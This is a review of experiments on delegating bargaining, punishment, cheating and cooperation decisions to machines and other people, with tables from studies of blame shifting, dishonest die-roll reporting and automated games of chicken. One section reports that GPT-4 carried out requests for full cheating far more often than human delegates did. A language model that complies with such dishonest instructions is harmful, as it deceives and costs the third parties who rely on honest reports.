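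This is fairly good news for a principal who wants to be firm. A machine could stand up for itself without losing people's cooperation, as long as it would also act fairly. But Wang and colleagues didn't present the machines as anyone's delegates, and the personas differed in many ways besides how often they broke promises.

In Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, the penalty for the AI label showed no clear sign of shrinking over ten rounds with the same partners. This is also puzzling, because the players with the label were humans and behaved like humans. Conversation might explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues' students read messages from the machine, while Godazgar and colleagues' players could communicate only by proposing and accepting splits. A gap in offers can also sustain itself if players with the AI label respond to repeated poor offers by settling for less, which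 confirms their opponents' low expectations of "AI" players.

### Hostility, low regard or different expectations?

People might treat the principal worse because they see delegation to a machine as hostile, because they care less about someone they deal with through a machine, or because they expect the machine to act differently from a person. Godazgar and colleagues say their design can't separate low regard for the principal from expectations about the machine. Dvorak and colleagues' games can partly separate the two, because a player's feelings and predictions matter more in some games than in others.

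People's expectations of the machine play a part. In the coordination game, players picked Earth, the most popular planet, less often when they faced ChatGPT, even though a player who picks an unpopular planet to spite his partner also hurts himself. They were probably unsure what ChatGPT would pick, and it did rarely pick Earth.

The stag hunt also suggests that people doubted the machine. A player who cooperates earns 8 if the other player cooperates and 1 if not, while a player who defects earns 5 or 4 respectively. Anyone who cares only about money should therefore cooperate if they think the other player is more likely than not to cooperate. Some players who would have cooperated with a person must have thought ChatGPT too unlikely to cooperate. They were wrong, because ChatGPT always cooperated.

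In the trust game, receivers returned 8% less if ChatGPT, rather than the sender, had decided to trust them. Expectations can't explain this, because the receivers had nothing left to predict once the money had been sent, and whatever they returned went to a person. Players also told Dvorak and colleagues that they cared less about equality when AI decided for the other person. Both findings are consistent with people having lower regard for the principal. But the receivers may have felt less need to repay a favour that the principal hadn't personally decided to do.

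Wang and colleagues' study of a cooperative machine gives a clearer example of low regard, at least for a machine with no person behind it. The students rated the machine as more trustworthy and likable than their fellow students, and after a few rounds they had good reason to expect it to cooperate. They still took advantage of it more often than they did of fellow students. Hostility doesn't explain this well, since people don't usually resent a partner they like.

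There is little sign of hostility elsewhere either. Responders who felt insulted by the use of ChatGPT should have turned down offers they would have taken from a person, but Dvorak and colleagues' responders raised the minimum offer they would accept by an average of only 0.05 units out of 10. However, these experiments didn't ask people whether they thought the principal meant them harm, and none included an announced threat of punishment. People who aren't offended by a modest offer from a machine might still be offended if it threatened them.

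The lower offers in the ultimatum game are harder to interpret, and they are the result most relevant to threats. A proposer might offer less to ChatGPT because he cares less about being fair to it, or because he thinks it will accept less. ChatGPT did accept lower offers than people did. If proposers guessed this, handing the decision to ChatGPT made the threat of rejection less credible. Something similar happened to Fershtman and Gneezy's responders when they sent human delegates whose incentives the proposers couldn't see.

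A visible, binding minimum should prevent most of this. The proposer knows the lowest offer that will be accepted, so he can't offer slightly less without losing the deal. He can still treat the principal worse by refusing to deal, but that would cost him money too. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, people were much more willing to offer slightly less to someone using ChatGPT than to reject an offer.

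## Does delegation shift blame away from the person who delegates?

Delegation shifts blame, at least when the delegate is a person who makes the final decision. Someone who lets another person choose an unfair outcome loses much less money to punishment than someone who chooses it personally. The evidence that delegating to a machine also shifts blame is much weaker. People seem to blame delegates mainly for what they decide, so a delegate that binds someone to a threat, and has nothing left to decide, may shift little blame.

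### Letting someone else be unfair

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had groups of four students in Zurich divide 20 points. Each group had a principal, a potential delegate and two receivers. The fair division gave everyone 5 points, while the unfair one gave the principal and the delegate 9 each and the receivers 1 each. The principal could pick a division or leave the choice to the delegate, who couldn't refuse. One randomly selected receiver could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the other players, in any combination.

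The receivers said in advance what they would do in each case. On average, they took the following numbers of points.

| What happened | Taken from the principal | Taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Principal chose the unfair division | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Delegate chose the unfair division | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Delegate chose the fair division | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Principal chose the fair division | 0.19 | 0.15 |

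Delegating cut the principal's punishment for an unfair outcome by about 70%. Receivers took about five points in total whether or not the principal delegated, but when the principal did, they took most of those points from someone else.

Many principals anticipated this. When receivers could punish, 56% delegated, compared with 17% when they couldn't. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected payoff of 5.93 points given how delegates and receivers behaved, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair division and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

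Even with practice, receivers continued to punish principals less when a delegate made the unfair choice. In a version with ten rounds and changing groups, they took 3.43 points from principals who were unfair themselves and 0.86 from those whose delegates were unfair, with no trend over time. The principals did learn to delegate more, from 53% of cases in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

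In another version, the principal could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair division. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from the principal, compared with 4.64 from a principal who chose that division directly. Delegating to a die reduced the blame on the principal, but much less than delegating to a human did, even though the human delegates happened to choose the unfair division equally often. One reason may be that receivers could not take points from the die.

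### Who made the harm more likely?

Bartling and Fischbacher propose that receivers hold each person responsible for how much he or she raised the chance of the unfair outcome. In their data, six of 36 principals chose the unfair division themselves and 20 delegated. Eight of those 20 delegates chose the unfair division. Before anybody moved, the chance of an unfair outcome was therefore 14 in 36, or about 39%. Delegating raised it to 40%, and an unfair delegate then raised it to 100%. By this measure, the principal bears about 2% of the responsibility and the delegate bears the rest.

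The receivers were harsher on principals than that. About a quarter of the points they took from the pair came from the principal. Some of this punishment probably had nothing to do with delegating, because receivers also took 0.75 points from delegates who had merely profited from the principal's unfairness. Still, the measure accounted for 42% of the variation in punishment across the one-round versions, compared with 37% for a measure that combined the unfairness of the outcome with the unkindness of each person's choice.

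The measure does not account for good intentions, and the receivers didn't either. They took 0.24 points from a principal whose delegate acted fairly and 1.31 from one whose delegate didn't, although both principals had done the same thing. If people judge threats this way, they will blame a principal most when a threat fails and has to be carried out, and neighbours would have little reason to complain about a seller whose $150 limit never turns anyone away.

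Blame should also depend on what else the principal could have done. When Bartling and Fischbacher removed the principal's option to choose the unfair division, delegating became the least kind option left. Receivers then took 2.85 points from an unfair delegate, down from 3.96. But the points they took from the principal rose only from 1.31 to 1.53, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

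### Delegates who can't do any better

In the main Zurich experiment, the delegate could always choose the fair division. People don't reliably blame the principal more when the delegate has no fair option, though it would be reasonable to do so.

In an experiment in Coffman (2011), *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, one player could either divide $10 with a poorer player or take money from an intermediary. The intermediary then had to divide $10 with the poorer player but keep at least as much as the first player had taken, so taking the full $10 left nothing to share. An onlooker who saw all this could punish only the first player. Onlookers punished that player less for taking $10 from the intermediary than for keeping $10 from the poorer player directly, although the poorer player got nothing in both cases.

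This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people assign blame by working out who caused what, because the first player had left the intermediary powerless and the onlookers could not punish the intermediary instead. Coffman's explanation is that people judge an act by the fairness of its direct consequences, so acting through another person makes the act look better.

In Oexl and Grossman's *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary* (2013), delegates could choose only between two unfair outcomes. People still punished delegates who made this choice more than those who stood by while the principal chose. They did not punish delegates more for merely starting a random draw between the two outcomes. Delegates can apparently attract blame without having the power to prevent harm, but only if they appear to be making a choice.

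Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, points out that experiments of this kind measure blameworthy behaviour only indirectly, through unequal divisions of money. Keeping too much of a windfall is a fairly mild offence. Threatening somebody is more obviously deliberate, and people may be less willing to accept a third person's involvement as an excuse.

### Pretending to delegate

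If delegating brings less blame, people have a reason to make a decision themselves and say that someone else made it. Sutan and Vranceanu tested this with 255 students in Dijon, using an ultimatum game over 200 units. A proposer could openly offer the responder 80 units, or pay a delegate to choose between offers of 80 and 30. In two of the three versions, the proposer could also choose the offer of 30 and tell the responder that a delegate had chosen it. If the responder accepted, the supposed delegate earned 10 units for going along with the lie.

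| Version | Proposers who lied | Offers of 30 that responders accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Small separate trial with no delegate | – | 54% |
| Honest delegation only | – | 66% |
| Proposer can lie | 43% | 72% |
| Proposer can lie, but the delegate can refuse to play along | 53% | 85% |

Lying was the proposer's most profitable strategy in both versions that allowed it, though in the first of these it earned only about one unit more than an honest offer of 80. In the last version, 19% of delegates gave up their fee rather than cooperate. More proposers tried to lie in that version, so the share who succeeded hardly changed.

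It is less clear that the lies worked by shifting blame. When proposers could lie but delegates couldn't refuse, 116 of the 148 low offers involved lies. Responders had reason to suspect that the delegate had decided nothing, yet they accepted these offers at least as often as when delegation was always real. Perhaps they believed the message or didn't want the delegate to lose a fee. Sutan and Vranceanu also suggest that responders in the last version were comforted by the possibility that someone in the chain had been honest. In the versions with a delegate, proposers couldn't openly make a low offer, so the experiment can't show how responders would have treated one without the excuse.

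An excuse can also backfire. Garofalo and Rott compared unfair decisions announced by the decision maker with ones announced by a spokesperson. When it was possible to shift blame, receivers punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson made the announcement. Spokespeople tended to express regret, while decision makers tended to explain why the decision was necessary, and receivers seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to dodge blame. Buyers may therefore react worse to an automatic email saying that the seller is terribly sorry than to one that states her minimum price.

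### Losing the credit

Bartling and Fischbacher quote Machiavelli's advice that princes should leave unpopular measures to others and win favours themselves. Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving Credit*, tested the second part of this advice online with American students. They used the Zurich game, but let receivers award a total of up to seven extra points to the principal and the delegate, at no cost to themselves.

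Principals who chose the fair division themselves received 3.24 points on average. When a delegate chose it, the delegate received 3.16 and the principal 2.13. Principals therefore got about as much credit for a fair choice they delegated as delegates got for one they took no part in (2.05).

A principal who delegated to a die, by contrast, received 2.76 points when it chose the fair division, not significantly less than the 3.01 for choosing it in person. Together with the Zurich result, this suggests that delegating to a device might reduce the blame for an unfair outcome without much reducing the credit for a fair one. But receivers in Argenton and colleagues' experiment gave principals about the same small reward after an unfair outcome whether the principal (1.01 points) or the die (1.24 points) had chosen it. The die may have made less difference there than in Zurich because receivers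 could express disapproval only by withholding rewards.

The camera seller on eBay could follow Machiavelli's advice by letting the software reject the buyer's $130 offer and then writing to him herself with a counteroffer of $140. She would get credit for the concession, and he might blame the software for the refusal. But he would also learn that the software's refusals aren't final, which would make the next one less credible.

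### When the delegate is a machine

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) compared human and machine delegates directly. At a German university, 149 participants solved ten visual logic puzzles. Each then chose whether another participant's bonus would depend on the chooser's own answers or on a delegate's. The delegate was another participant for about half of them and an algorithm for the rest. Feier and colleagues matched the algorithm's error rate to that of the people in the room and told participants the rate. A computer picked one puzzle at random, and the recipient got the bonus if the answer to it was right.

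The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to 40 units, with 10 units worth €1. The average adjustments in the table are all positive, so a "punishment" here is usually a smaller reward.

| Outcome and type of delegate | Chooser used own work | Chooser delegated | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, human | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 | 0.559 |
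| Wrong answer, machine | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 | 0.041 |
| Right answer, human | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.66 | 0.720 |
| Right answer, machine | 23.78 | 27.00 | 3.22 | 0.106 |

Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than by delegating to other people, but their tests don't establish this. They compared delegating with using one's own work separately in the human group and the machine group. The difference was significant in only one group, which doesn't show that the two groups differed, and they report no test of whether they did.

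The published figures allow a rough version of the missing test. After a wrong answer, delegating earned 4.43 extra units in the machine group and 0.97 in the human group, a gap of 3.46. The p-values and group sizes imply a standard error of about 2.7 for that gap, and so a p-value of about 0.2. A gap that large would turn up fairly often even if people treated the two kinds of delegation alike.

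The results for right answers also cast doubt on blame shifting. People who delegated to the machine received 3.22 extra units when it succeeded, nearly as many as when it failed. The 3.22-unit difference isn't statistically significant, but the similarity suggests that evaluators may have approved of using the machine, perhaps because it seemed a sensible way to help. Blame shifting would be a better explanation if the extra units had appeared only after failures.

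The experiment also differs from a threat because the machine's wrong answers were mistakes, whereas a program that turns down $130 has done what its owner wanted. The choosers gained nothing from a wrong answer, and most were presumably trying to help.

By contrast, *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) describes a trust-game experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which impartial observers rewarded people more for delegating to a person than for delegating to a computer, whatever the outcome. The algorithm copied human behaviour exactly, so the observers weren't reacting to worse performance.

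### Sharing a decision and taking advice

Kirchkamp and Strobel's own experiment studied how much responsibility decision makers feel, rather than how much others blame them. Players in Jena were paired, and each chose between a fair and an unfair division. The unfair one took effect only if both chose it. In some groups, a computer chose for the second player, picking each option as often as people had in earlier sessions.

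Players felt about 14 points less responsible for the outcome, on a 100-point scale, when they shared the decision with a person than when they decided alone. Sharing it with a computer reduced their sense of responsibility by about as much. Guilt and the number of unfair choices didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of partner either. The guilt estimate is imprecise, however, and a difference of 10 points in either direction would fit the data.

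The evidence on punishment is more precise for cases where a machine only gives advice. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, had people choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 and giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the decision maker.

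| Before a selfish choice, the decision maker had read | Points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| No advice | 5.41 |
| Selfish advice from a person | 4.35 |
| Selfish advice from AI | 4.33 |
| Generous advice from a person | 6.21 |
| Generous advice from AI | 6.03 |

Following selfish advice reduced punishment by about a fifth, whether the advice came from a person or from AI. The sample was large enough to rule out a difference in punishment of more than about a third of a point between the two sources. The evaluators considered the decision maker slightly more responsible for following AI than for following a person, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, but they didn't spend more on punishment. They couldn't punish the adviser, so they may have given little thought to whether it was a person or AI.

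A reduction of a fifth is small compared with the 70% reduction from delegating in Zurich. The games differ in many ways, but one obvious explanation is that a person who takes advice still makes the final decision. If so, a seller who asks a chatbot whether to refuse $130 and then refuses it would keep most of the blame.

### Do people hand hard choices to machines?

Feier and colleagues found little sign that people used the machine to avoid punishment. In their experiment, 56.2% of participants delegated when the delegate was a machine and 46.1% when it was a person, a difference that wasn't significant (p = 0.28). The people who delegated were mainly those who thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

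Hüholt and Szech (2026), *Trusting machines with morality*, found a gap of almost the same size in a much larger sample, which was big enough to distinguish the gap from chance. Its 5,639 participants chose between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A supplements for seven. They could decide themselves or delegate the choice to AI or to another participant. In the first experiment, mostly with students, 17% delegated when they could use AI and 6.75% when they could use a person. In the second, with broader German and American samples, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Feier and colleagues' experiment was probably too small to detect a gap of ten percentage points, so it doesn't show that people are indifferent between delegating to AI and delegating to a person.

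Nobody could punish the participants in Hüholt and Szech's study, and they had no money of their own at stake, so if they were escaping anything, it was the feeling of being responsible. Hüholt and Szech offer two pieces of evidence that they were escaping this feeling. First, participants delegated to AI more often when the donation was real (29.7%) than when it was hypothetical (25.9%), but delegated to people less often (15.9% compared with 20.7%). Second, those who could delegate to AI rated its ability to make such decisions about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale when the donation was real, while those who could delegate only to a person showed no such change. Hüholt and Szech infer that people talk themselves into trusting AI when they want to avoid a decision.

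The participants' own explanations don't fit this well. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to a person said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 19% of those who delegated to AI. The most common reason for choosing AI was that it would decide better. That answer could reflect self-deception or a sincere belief that a computer could compare two charities.

People who delegated also felt less responsible than those who didn't, especially if they had delegated to AI. Delegating may have made them feel less responsible, or people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate. Feeling less responsible might also lead people to give a machine harsher or more dishonest instructions, but this study couldn't test that because participants gave the AI no instructions.

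### Can a delegate be binding and still take the blame?

These experiments suggest that blame should move to a delegate when the delegate had a real choice and used it in a way the principal had no particular reason to expect. Suppose the camera seller goes on holiday and asks a friend to deal with any offers as he sees fit. If he turns down the teacher's $130, the neighbours will mostly blame him. They should go back to blaming the seller if they learn that she picked him because he never gives way, or that she told him to refuse anything below $150.

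Bartling and Fischbacher's measure shows why this is a problem for threats. Suppose the neighbours initially think the teacher's offer has a 20% chance of failing. The seller raises that chance by choosing who or what will handle the offer, and the refusal then raises it to 100%. The seller's share of the responsibility is the fraction of this 80-point increase that came from her choice.

| Who handles the offer | Chance of refusing $130 | Seller's share of responsibility |
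|---|---|---|
| A friend who decides freely | 40% | 25% |
| A friend known to be tough | 80% | 75% |
| A program that must refuse | 100% | 100% |

The middle column also shows how credible the threat is, if the buyer has the same beliefs as the neighbours. The delegate is convincing because the refusal is settled before the buyer makes an offer, which is also why the refusal is the seller's own doing.

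She may not need to go that far. The original camera buyer would pay $150 once he thought the chance of refusal was above one third, so the easygoing friend would persuade him and would take most of the blame if somebody else's offer failed. The conflict is sharper when the threat is small compared with the demand. A target who would gain four times as much from successful defiance as he would lose if punished gives in only if the threat's credibility is above 80%. With a delegate that reliable, the principal would keep more than three quarters of the responsibility.

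People may blame principals less than the measure predicts. The measure assigns no responsibility to chance, so a principal who made harm more likely by rolling a die should bear full responsibility, yet the Zurich receivers took about a third fewer points from such principals. Coffman's onlookers were lenient even when the first player had left the intermediary with nothing to give, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to a binding delegate. But that intermediary was a person, and a program with a fixed limit is more like Oexl and Grossman's delegate who only started a random draw. People blamed that delegate no more than a bystander.

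A language model might attract more blame than a fixed rule because it seems to choose, taking a buyer's messages into account and wording its own refusals. Feier and colleagues deliberately gave their algorithm no name, voice or human appearance. They think a more humanlike machine could produce quite different results, partly because people more readily attribute guilt to something that seems to work as they do. If so, the machines that take the most blame would also be among the least able to make a threat binding, because buyers may be able to persuade them to change their decisions.

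The principal could try telling different people different things. The seller would assure the buyer that she has fixed the limit and can't change it, but tell the neighbours that the software made the decision. Sutan and Vranceanu's proposers got away with something similar because responders couldn't check. This is harder when everyone hears the same announcement, such as a government's public declaration that its weapons will fire automatically at anyone who crosses a line.

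## Do people act more aggressively through a machine?

Sometimes they do. People cheat more when they can leave the cheating to a machine, especially if they can give it a vague goal instead of telling it to lie. But in several experiments, people cooperated more when they programmed a machine to play for them than when they played themselves. Nobody in these experiments programmed a machine to threaten anyone. The closest cases are games of chicken, where early results suggest that people yield less often when a machine plays for them.

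The camera buyer might suspect that a seller who has a program bargain for her is trying to get as much money from him as she can. People tend to treat someone with a machine delegate a little worse. This would be more reasonable if people with machine delegates actually behaved worse.

### Cheating without saying so

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people to report die rolls that only they could see. Each person reported ten rolls and earned the total in cents. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

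Some people reported the rolls themselves. The others left the reporting to a program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

- writing a rule for each number, such as "when I roll a 2, report a 5"
- choosing one of three sets of example reports to train it on: one honest, one partly inflated and one made up entirely of sixes
- setting a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit"

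| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through a choice of training data | about 50% |
| Through a goal on the dial | about 15% |

People who cheat by giving a machine explicit rules have to spell out the lie, but those who set a dial can claim they asked only for profit. *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, compares using the dial to telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how they do it.

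The figure for the dial may exaggerate the effect. Only one of its seven positions was for accuracy alone, so people who set it at random would have chosen that position about 14% of the time. But random choices can't fully explain the result, because between a third and a half of the people who cheated with the dial did so to the fullest extent. Random choices among the other six positions would have led only one in six to do so. The effect of vague instructions also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest groups.

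In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate when the method was vaguer, but about half delegated whichever method was on offer. Those who chose to delegate were about as honest as those who had to. Delegating to machines therefore seems to have made ordinary people less honest, rather than attracting unusually dishonest people. The buyer would learn more from the seller's instructions to her program than from knowing that she uses one.

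### Orders that people refuse

Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human delegate and a language model. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the rate for explicit rules. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

A tax game gave a slightly different result. People earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

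The delegates themselves differed much more. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, gives these rates of compliance with requests for full cheating, such as "please cheat for the maximum":

| Task | Human delegates who complied | Compliance by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
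| Declaring income | 26% | 61% |

Many of the human delegates stayed honest even though they could have earned a bonus by doing what the principal wanted. The gap between the human and machine delegates remained when Köbis and colleagues gave the machines instructions meant for people and gave people instructions meant for machines, so differences in wording don't explain it.

This could make some threats more credible. A person told to do something cruel might refuse, which is why Schelling's extortionists hired sadists. A principal with an obedient machine may not need to look for a delegate with the right temperament, though people do look for one when they can. In another of Köbis and colleagues' experiments, principals chose among delegates after seeing how each had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest delegates, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick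 a fully dishonest one if it was a machine.

Whether a model follows a dishonest instruction also depends on its other instructions. Köbis and colleagues tested three warnings against dishonesty, placed either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the principal's message. The most effective was an explicit ban at the end of the message: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective. The four models tested, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current models may refuse more or fewer of these requests.

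### An excuse to keep the money

When people cheat on a die roll, only the researchers lose money. Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, studied a case with a more obvious victim. In their $10 dictator game, the dictator could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for payment.

About 35% of dictators did this, although it made the experiment take much longer. These dictators gave away significantly less money. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of having any go-between, Tontrup and Sprigman ran a control group in which an ordinary computer program followed the same steps as ChatGPT. They conclude that dictators felt less responsible when they could pass some responsibility to an AI.

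Some dictators might have decided to keep more money first and involved ChatGPT as a result. This could be true even though generally generous people were more likely to involve ChatGPT, because a generous person who wants to keep the money just this once has the most use for an excuse.

### Programming a machine to be nice

By contrast, the earlier *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) found in an experiment that people cooperated more when programming a self-driving car than when "driving" it themselves. Gratch had expected the opposite because earlier work suggested that human go-betweens make people more selfish, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

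Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first of the experiments, in which 96 Americans played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. Each player decided whether to turn on the air conditioning after their car stopped. Leaving it off saved energy and was better for everyone, but each player did better individually by turning it on. Half decided at each of ten stops, and half programmed the choice beforehand. Those who programmed it left the air conditioning off more often.

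De Melo and colleagues think that people who plan ahead pay less attention to immediate rewards, such as a cool car. The hot car was hypothetical, but the effect also appeared in an abstract version of the game. It persisted when people could change their minds at any time, so it doesn't seem to depend on commitment.

The gain in fairness from acting through an agent may not depend on machines either. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) note in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* that, in de Melo and colleagues' 2018 experiments, people were also fairer when they simply said in advance what they would do in each situation, with no mention of programming. But they also cite several studies of negotiation and trading in which people designed programs that were *more* selfish than people usually are. The camera seller might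 therefore set a lower minimum in advance than she would insist on during a heated argument, but the buyer can't count on that.

### Sharing a risk

Fernández Domingos and colleagues used a game in which a group has to avoid a shared loss. Six players each start with 40 units of money and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that they all lose everything. The fund reaches the target exactly if each player contributes 20 in total.

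In some groups, people played for themselves. In a second set of groups, they chose one of five ready-made programs to play for them, and in a third, they configured their own. They couldn't intervene after choosing or configuring a program. A fourth set of groups combined three people with three programs.

| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 8 |
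| Ready-made programs | 15 | 13 |
| Programs that people configured | 8 | 7 |
| Three people and three programs | 16 | 11 |

Groups that delegated to programs failed less often (3 of 23) than groups of people who played for themselves (4 of 12). But with so few groups, a difference at least that large would turn up about one time in five even if delegation had no effect. People's choice of programs is stronger evidence. They chose generous programs more often, and programs that never contributed less often, than a model based on people's own play predicted.

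Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that a program works as a commitment device because it keeps contributing when its owner might have felt betrayed and stopped. Still, most people who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time.

### Mistakes that nobody can fix in time

Programs in a later, larger experiment could be generous and still miss their group's target. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) had 460 people play in groups of four. Groups that missed a target of 80 had a 50% chance of losing everything. A player who gave 20 to a successful group kept 20, and one who gave nothing to a group that failed also kept 20 on average, so players had no strong financial reason to aim for the target.

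People who delegated filled in a table that set how much their program would contribute, based on what the others had given in the previous round. They could also choose a fund level at which the program would switch to a second strategy. They could not change these settings during the game.

When the options in each round were 0, 2 and 4, the groups with programs contributed more than the groups without them, but they didn't reach the target significantly more often. When players could also give 1 or 3, 91% of the groups without programs reached the target, compared with about half of those with programs. The groups with programs contributed close to the target on average, but some overshot it and others fell just short.

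If the fund is at 76 before the last round, a person can see this and add the missing 4, while a program that follows its table might add 2 and lose everyone's money. The rule against changing a program during play makes the program a commitment, but it also prevents anyone from correcting a small mistake. The same would be true of an automated threat with a slightly wrong trigger.

The groups then played again, with a chance to reprogram. People whose programs had failed gave more in the second game, but groups that had played for themselves and failed contributed less than those that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who delegate may be calmer, or may interpret a low contribution as a programming mistake instead of a betrayal. If targets interpreted harsh behaviour by a machine in the same way, delegation could reduce perceived hostility. However, only seven groups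 without programs failed the first game, which is a small sample for comparing reactions to failure. The participants had also programmed machines themselves, so they knew how easy it was to get one wrong.

### Playing chicken through a machine

Terrucha and Köbis have since compared four games in one research programme, *Delegation to artificial intelligence in social dilemmas*. People played for themselves, had to delegate to AI, or chose whether to delegate. Those who delegated could control the AI through rules, goals, training data or written prompts, as in Köbis and colleagues' experiments.

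According to a July 2026 summary of the first results by RC Trust (2026), the research centre where both work, delegation increased generosity in the dictator game but reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game (also called chicken). People were also more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money than playing for themselves.

RC Trust reports only the direction of each effect, without rates, margins of error or a breakdown by type of AI. It gives 3,200 participants as the planned size of the research, not as the number behind the first results. The game of chicken most resembles a threat, because cooperating in it means yielding, but the results don't yet show whether the effect there is large.

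Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, report much fuller results from a game of chicken with small robotic cars. Pairs of people controlled the cars over the internet and drove them towards each other on a single-lane road. Each driver earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the other end quickly. Pulling off the road cut a car's speed by 75%, so each driver wanted the other to pull over.

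Let b be what a driver can earn with a clear road, and c the cost of pulling over. Each cell gives your payoff.

| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You go straight | 0, or b − c* with automatic steering | b |
| You swerve | b − c | b − c |

With ordinary controls, if both drivers go straight, they crash and earn nothing. Automatic steering makes both cars swerve at the last moment, which costs each driver c*. If c* is no larger than c, going straight is always at least as good as swerving. Some pairs instead had automatic braking, which stopped the cars once before a collision but left the drivers to decide who should give way.

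| Controls | Rounds in which one driver gave way | Rounds of taking turns, without messages | Rounds of taking turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

The first column covers pairs who couldn't communicate. Pairs in the last column could send "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" while facing each other. This helped them take turns unless they had automatic steering.

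Drivers with automatic steering had little reason to yield, though their choices look aggressive. Shirado and colleagues say that automatic steering turns the game of chicken into a prisoner's dilemma, but this is only partly right, because two drivers who both go straight earn at least as much as two who both swerve. Going straight harms the pair only if taking turns would have earned them more, which requires c* to be more than half of c. In the experiment, drivers with automatic steering earned more than those in any other group, even the pairs who took turns.

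Incentives don't fully explain the drivers' behavior, though. Some pairs had both automatic braking and automatic steering, which made the penalty for going straight large enough that taking turns gave the best payoff. They still took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, whether or not they could send messages. In another experiment, drivers used automatic steering for five rounds and manual controls for the next five. They did not give way significantly more often after the change, although there were only 15 such pairs.

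Automatic steering prevents either driver from credibly threatening a crash, because each knows that the other car will swerve. Throwing the steering wheel out of the window has the opposite effect, because that driver can no longer swerve. People may behave very differently with a machine that makes the worst outcome more likely, such as a weapon that fires automatically.

### Why do the results differ?

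Vague instructions are the best-supported explanation, because Köbis and colleagues varied the instructions while keeping the task the same. It would also explain why people often behaved well in the collective-risk games, where those who configured a program had to specify its contributions. But even explicit rules made people less honest about their die rolls, which Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected.

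Deciding in advance might make people behave better or worse. De Melo and colleagues and Terrucha and colleagues suggest that it can keep people from grabbing an immediate reward or reacting in anger. But it can also make dishonesty easier, because someone who reports ten die rolls personally has to tell a new lie each time, while someone who writes a rule can arrange all the lies at once, before seeing any rolls. A threat fixed in advance could be more measured than one made in anger, or harsher because the person who set it won't be there to carry it out.

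The effect of distance from the victim is harder to assess because people in these experiments mostly dealt with strangers through a computer whether or not they delegated, so delegating added little distance. Tontrup and Sprigman designed their control program to rule out distance as an explanation, and they attribute the lower transfers to the AI's apparent responsibility. Contact was more clearly lost in the driving experiment, where drivers with automatic steering approached so fast that they often passed each other before a message could arrive. A seller who never reads her buyers' messages may similarly miss a chance to settle.

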